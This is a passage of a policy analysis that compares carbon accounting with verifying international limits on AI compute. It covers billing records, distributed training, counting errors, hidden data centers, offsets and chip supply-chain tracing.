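### What billing records contain

Cloud companies already keep some of the necessary records. Some charge for AI compute by the minute or second, and charge separately for storage and network use, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026). To bill correctly, a provider has to know which account used what kind of chip and for how long.

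| Remedy | What billing records could supply | What it would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Corresponding adjustments | Rented chip-hours for each customer | The customer's home country and a matching entry |
| Conditions on chip exports | How much compute a data center sells to each customer | The location of the chips and the customer's parent company |
| Conditions on AI services | Rented compute behind a service | Where and how the developer trained the model |
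| Accounts for cloud companies | All rented chip-hours | The company's own use |
| Market access | The same as for the condition it enforces | A way to check records kept abroad |

Corresponding adjustments depend on these records the most, because a single count of chips misses short rentals. The records would need some correction first, because a customer may pay for reserved chips that sit idle, and if Microsoft rents chips from a smaller company and rents them out again, both companies' bills include the same hours.

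The name on a bill can also be misleading. Nvidia bills about 22 percent of its revenue to Singapore, but according to Caijing, more than 99 percent of the chips billed there go elsewhere. A developer could similarly pay for its cloud compute through a foreign subsidiary. ChinaTalk argues that the US government can't enforce its existing policies without some form of customer identification. Providers would have to trace each large customer to its parent company, as the new US rule already requires in the cases it covers.

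Bills don't show what a customer computed, either. The US exemption for recommendation systems depends on that information, since a social media company could rent the same chips to rank videos or train a chatbot. A company that trains its own models on its own chips may not send anyone a bill. For unbilled hours, inspectors would need records of the work, like the ones Scher and Thiergart propose.

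## Where does the comparison with carbon break down?

Climate rules rely on physical facts about CO2, and several of those facts don't hold for AI chips. These differences cause fewer problems for an agreement that sets a cap on yearly compute use, which resembles a carbon budget, than for one that bans large training runs.

### Ten small clusters and one large one

CO2 spreads through the whole atmosphere, so a ton does the same harm wherever someone emits it. Countries can therefore trade emission allowances without affecting the climate. But trading chip allowances can change which models countries are able to train. Suppose ten countries may each run 10,000 chips, and nine of them sell their allowances to the tenth. The total is still 100,000 chips, but the tenth country can now put them all in one cluster and train much larger models.

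The table shows how long a training run takes on H100s at 40 percent of their maximum speed.

| Size of the run | On 10,000 chips | On 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10^25 FLOP | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10^26 FLOP | 9.5 months | 29 days |
| 10^27 FLOP | 8 years | 9.5 months |

Concentration hardly matters if the limit is 10^24 FLOP, because either cluster could exceed it within days, but it matters a lot at 10^27, the highest limit in the proposed agreements. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* puts the median time between a leading chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it at 3.9 years, so a small cluster would be obsolete long before it finished a run of 10^27 FLOP. Under a high limit, free trading of allowances would be dangerous, and a national total would be a poor guide to which models a country could train.

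Ten clusters can't simply act as one, because the chips in a training run must constantly exchange results. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model with 671 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) over ordinary home connections would take 5,000 years if the computers synchronized after every batch of data.

Newer methods let each site train alone for longer between exchanges of results. In one 2023 experiment, sites took up to 500 training steps between exchanges with only a small loss in performance. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a later test in which a 12-billion-parameter model trained across four regions of the United States matched the quality of training in a single data center. According to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), developers have already trained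 several frontier models by combining data centers.

Splitting a training run across sites still makes it less efficient. Epoch AI reports that going from one site to eight has about the same effect as dividing the training compute by 1.5. By that measure, eight clusters of 10,000 chips would be worth about 53,000 chips in one place. In late 2025, runs over the public internet used about a thousandth of the compute of the largest runs. Their compute was growing faster than that of frontier runs, but Epoch AI doubted that small developers could gather enough chips to catch up this decade. A government that linked its own data centers wouldn't have the problem of gathering chips.

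Concentration matters less when the concern is how many copies of a model a country can run. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that many small sites could together rival one large deployment while each is too small to detect. In this case, ten clusters of 10,000 chips matter nearly as much as one of 100,000, so a national total makes sense.

A unit of compute is a less stable measure than a ton of CO2. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing power grew only 2.6-fold. Each unit of compute could therefore do about 77 percent more of this work than a year earlier.

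Some chips are also hard to convert into H100-equivalents. Nvidia's H20, designed for the Chinese market, counts as only 0.15 of an H100 because it does arithmetic slowly, so China's roughly 1.5 million H20s add about 224,000 H100-equivalents to its total. But the H20 has a lot of fast memory, and according to ChinaTalk it is arguably better than an H100 for running trained models. Climate statisticians have a milder version of this problem with methane, whose weight depends on whether they measure warming over 20 or 100 years.

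### Chips can change jobs, and models can be copied

A power station can burn a ton of coal only once, so a country can finalize its emissions inventory at the end of the year. But a chip can run a chatbot one day and train a new model the next, and it can also change users. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI as the owner of the data center Colossus 1 but Anthropic as its user.

A yearly record of past use is weak evidence of what a country can do next. A country that used 100,000 chips only to run chatbots throughout 2027 would report no large training run for that year, but it could start one on January 1, 2028 and pass 10^25 FLOP before January 4.

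The comparison also breaks down because training a model takes the same compute whether one copy exists or a thousand. If making 1,000 cars emits 5,000 tons of CO2, a consumption-based account can assign five tons to each car, and making another car adds about five more. But if statisticians divided the roughly 7 million chip-hours used for a 10^25 FLOP training run among ten copies of the model, and someone then made ten more, the statisticians would have to halve every earlier figure. A country that stole or downloaded a copy would have the model without using any training compute.

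Carbon, like compute, involves stocks as well as flows. A new coal plant will probably emit for decades, and the IPCC's *AR6 WGIII Chapter 02* has estimates of future emissions from existing and planned infrastructure. Governments could similarly keep a register of chips alongside an account of their use. Copies of a model also need chips to run on, so a cap on chip-hours would limit what a country could do with those copies.

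To prevent unauthorized copies, Scher and Thiergart suggest using strong security to keep a model's parameters inside a data center that inspectors monitor closely. This wouldn't help with models that developers publish for anyone to download.

### Work that moves in minutes

Steel mills take years to build, so production figures that arrive a year or two late are still reasonably accurate. Rented AI work can move between countries much faster. The four-region experiment used connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, and at the higher speed, a model with 671 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, could cross a border in about 18 minutes. A half-finished training run has several times as much data to move, but could probably still cross within a few hours.

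A training run can also be in several places at once. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes how developers could combine spare chips from Amazon, Google and Microsoft and work around outages. If one data center fails, the run loses only that site's most recent work. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) tested the same method, including in a run that mixed two types of Google chip.

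A developer could use these methods to avoid inspectors as well as outages. If it split a run of 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP equally among three countries, each might record only 4 × 10^23 FLOP, below a limit of 10^24 that the whole run exceeds. Reports every two years, as under the Paris Agreement, would reveal this far too late, and only if someone knew that the three parts belonged to one run.

Electricity moves across borders even faster than data center work, and climate inventories handle this by counting emissions at the power plant. Counting chips in the host country works similarly, because the number of chips stays the same when the customers change. The speed at which work can move is therefore a much bigger problem for the renter rule than for the host rule. Moving work also requires free chips at the destination, which can be hard to find. According to Epoch AI, leaders of most major AI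 companies say they want more chips than they can get.

### How much error is acceptable?

Climate inventories contain errors that would be alarming in a count of AI chips. *Compilation of uncertainty estimates reported in national greenhouse gas inventories* (Hercule, 2025) combines the official uncertainty estimates for 30 European countries. Their total emissions for 2023 are uncertain by 5 percent in either direction. The uncertainty is 3 percent for fuel combustion and 46 percent for forests and other land use. Governments also correct old figures. For example, *2024 UK Greenhouse Gas Emissions, Final Figures* revised the totals for every year since 1990.

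Errors of this size are tolerable because warming depends on emissions over decades. If a country emits a million tons over its target one year and a million under it the next, the climate effect is nearly the same as if it had met the target both years.

Now suppose inspectors report that a country has 100,000 H100s, but their count is 10 percent too low. They have missed about 10,000 chips. At 40 percent of maximum speed, each chip performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, and a 30-day month has about 2.6 million seconds:

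10,000 × 4 × 10^14 × 2.6 million ≈ 10^25 FLOP

According to Epoch AI, this is the amount of training compute at which the EU AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risks". The uncounted chips could train one such model every month. Scher and colleagues propose a lower limit of 10^24 FLOP, and an error of 1 percent would leave enough chips uncounted to train a model at that limit every month. In carbon accounting, a 10 percent gap between two multi-regional input-output (MRIO) models is a fairly good result.

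Current estimates are much less precise than that. ChinaTalk estimates with 90 percent confidence that Chinese companies have access to between 1.8 and 4.8 million H100-equivalents.

Averaging an allowance over several years doesn't work for training runs either. If a country is allowed an average of 10 million chip-hours a year over a decade, it could use 17 million in the first year, including 7 million for a run of 10^25 FLOP, and about 9.2 million in each of the other nine. It would meet its target but have the new model from the first year.

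However, the calculation assumes that the missing chips can work together. Ten uncounted chips at each of a thousand sites are much less worrying than a hidden cluster of 10,000, although better methods for distributed training would reduce the difference. And if the agreement only limits how much AI a country uses overall, an error of 10 percent may be acceptable. Random errors would be manageable under such an agreement, but deliberate omissions would be harder to deal with because the missing chips would be the ones someone most wanted to hide.

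### Reasons to hide chips

Governments sometimes have reasons to underreport emissions, but ordinary coal plants are rarely military secrets. Outsiders can also check emissions to some extent by measuring gases in the air, but they can't measure a data center's computations this way. Hercule's figures come from a European project that is developing these atmospheric measurements to verify national inventories.

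Chips can be useful for weapons, intelligence and cyberattacks, so a government may not want rivals to know how many it has or what it uses them for. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures on Chinese AI compute as lower bounds, partly because China's computing infrastructure is opaque.

How well outsiders can find a data center depends on its size. Koopmanschap and Barten compare three:

| H100s | Power | Typical cooling equipment | Can satellites identify it? |
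|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chiller plants | Usually |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled units like those on hospitals | Rarely |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air conditioning | No |

Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which a program that searched satellite images found every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. These results apply only if nobody tries to hide the building. If a government did, they think even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s could escape detection. Electricity records would help only somewhat, because smelters and cryptocurrency mines also use a lot of power around the clock.

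Self-reported inventories with expert review, as under the climate treaties, are therefore too weak for a compute agreement. Military exemptions would also matter more, because climate inventories can leave out military operations under the UN Charter without losing much, while a compute agreement that left out military data centers might exempt the most dangerous projects.

Stricter inspections might also let inspectors learn secrets unrelated to the agreement. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the risks of their proposal. A government could therefore refuse inspections even if it had nothing prohibited to hide.

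Technology could reduce this conflict. Scher and Thiergart describe a way to verify a chip's approximate location from how quickly it responds to servers around the world, without anyone entering the data center. But anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location, and the method wouldn't show what the chip was computing.

The largest sites are also hard to hide. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses satellite images, company disclosures and chip data to estimate that a data center in Inner Mongolia has 170 megawatts of power for its computers and the computing capacity of 81,000 H100s. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* suggests that satellite images could help verify future AI agreements. Governments would still need other methods for smaller or disguised sites.

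### Nothing takes a computation back

An airline can pay to have a ton of CO2 removed from the air, and if the removal lasts, it roughly cancels a ton the airline emitted. No project elsewhere can undo a training run this way. If a developer trains a prohibited model and pays another company to leave its chips idle, total compute use may stay the same, but the model still exists. The developer could promise to delete the model, but it would be hard to prove that no copies remained.

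A company might offer to destroy 10,000 old chips in return for permission to run 10,000 new ones. This resembles selling emission cuts that would have happened anyway, because the owner may have been about to scrap the old chips. The new chips would probably also be much faster. Offset schemes like CORSIA are therefore of little use as models for a ban on training runs.

Under a cap on total use, a company could free up about 88 million chip-hours for others by switching off 10,000 chips for a year, though this is closer to trading allowances than to offsetting. The draft by Scher and colleagues provides for continuously verifying that such chips stay off.

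### What makes compute easier to count

In some ways, compute is also easier to trace than carbon. Coal, oil and gas come from many countries, and greenhouse gases also come from cattle, soils and landfills, but leading AI chips depend on very few companies. According to Epoch AI, TSMC manufactures the chips, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of the high-speed memory, and the Dutch company ASML is the only company that makes the most complex machines used in production. Inspectors could follow new chips from these factories to the data centers.

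Because production grows so quickly, such a system would soon cover most of the world's compute. According to Epoch AI's *AI chip sales*, the last two years of shipments make up a large majority of the total. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the rate since 2024, tracking only new chips would cover about 84 percent of all compute after two years, even if no older chips wore out. An agreement that slowed production would take longer to reach that share, and millions of older chips could remain outside it.

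Serial numbers also make double counting easier to spot, whereas nobody can tell two tons of CO2 apart.

Most chips that matter for large training runs are probably in a limited number of places. A 2023 estimate cited by Koopmanschap and Barten put the worldwide number of data centers above 10 megawatts at 335 to 1,325, including those without AI chips. That number has surely grown, but it is still tiny compared with the number of farms, furnaces and vehicles in the world. If an agreement also had to cover sites with only 100 H100s, it would apply to 10,000 to 30,000 data centers, according to the same estimate.

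Finally, cloud companies' billing records come from metered use, whereas much of a carbon inventory relies on estimates. For example, many European countries use a standard factor to calculate nitrous oxide emissions from fertilized soil. According to Hercule, the IPCC put the uncertainty of this factor at 300 percent in 2006 and had reduced it to 80 percent by 2019. A cooperative data center could report its chip-hours far more accurately than these countries can estimate those emissions.

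These advantages would shrink if better algorithms let developers train dangerous models with less compute, because an agreement would then have to cover smaller sites.

### Would arms control or tax rules fit better?

Arms control fits a ban on large training runs better than carbon accounting does, because weapons treaties often limit what states possess and assume that the other side may cheat. But governments own most of the weapons those treaties cover, while private companies own most AI chips and rent many of them to foreign customers for harmless work. Tax rules are more useful for rented compute, since tax treaties already divide a multinational's income between the country where it operates and the one where it is based. However, a tax authority can correct a false return years later and collect the money with interest, whereas correcting a false compute report that late would help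 little if the report had hidden a dangerous training run.
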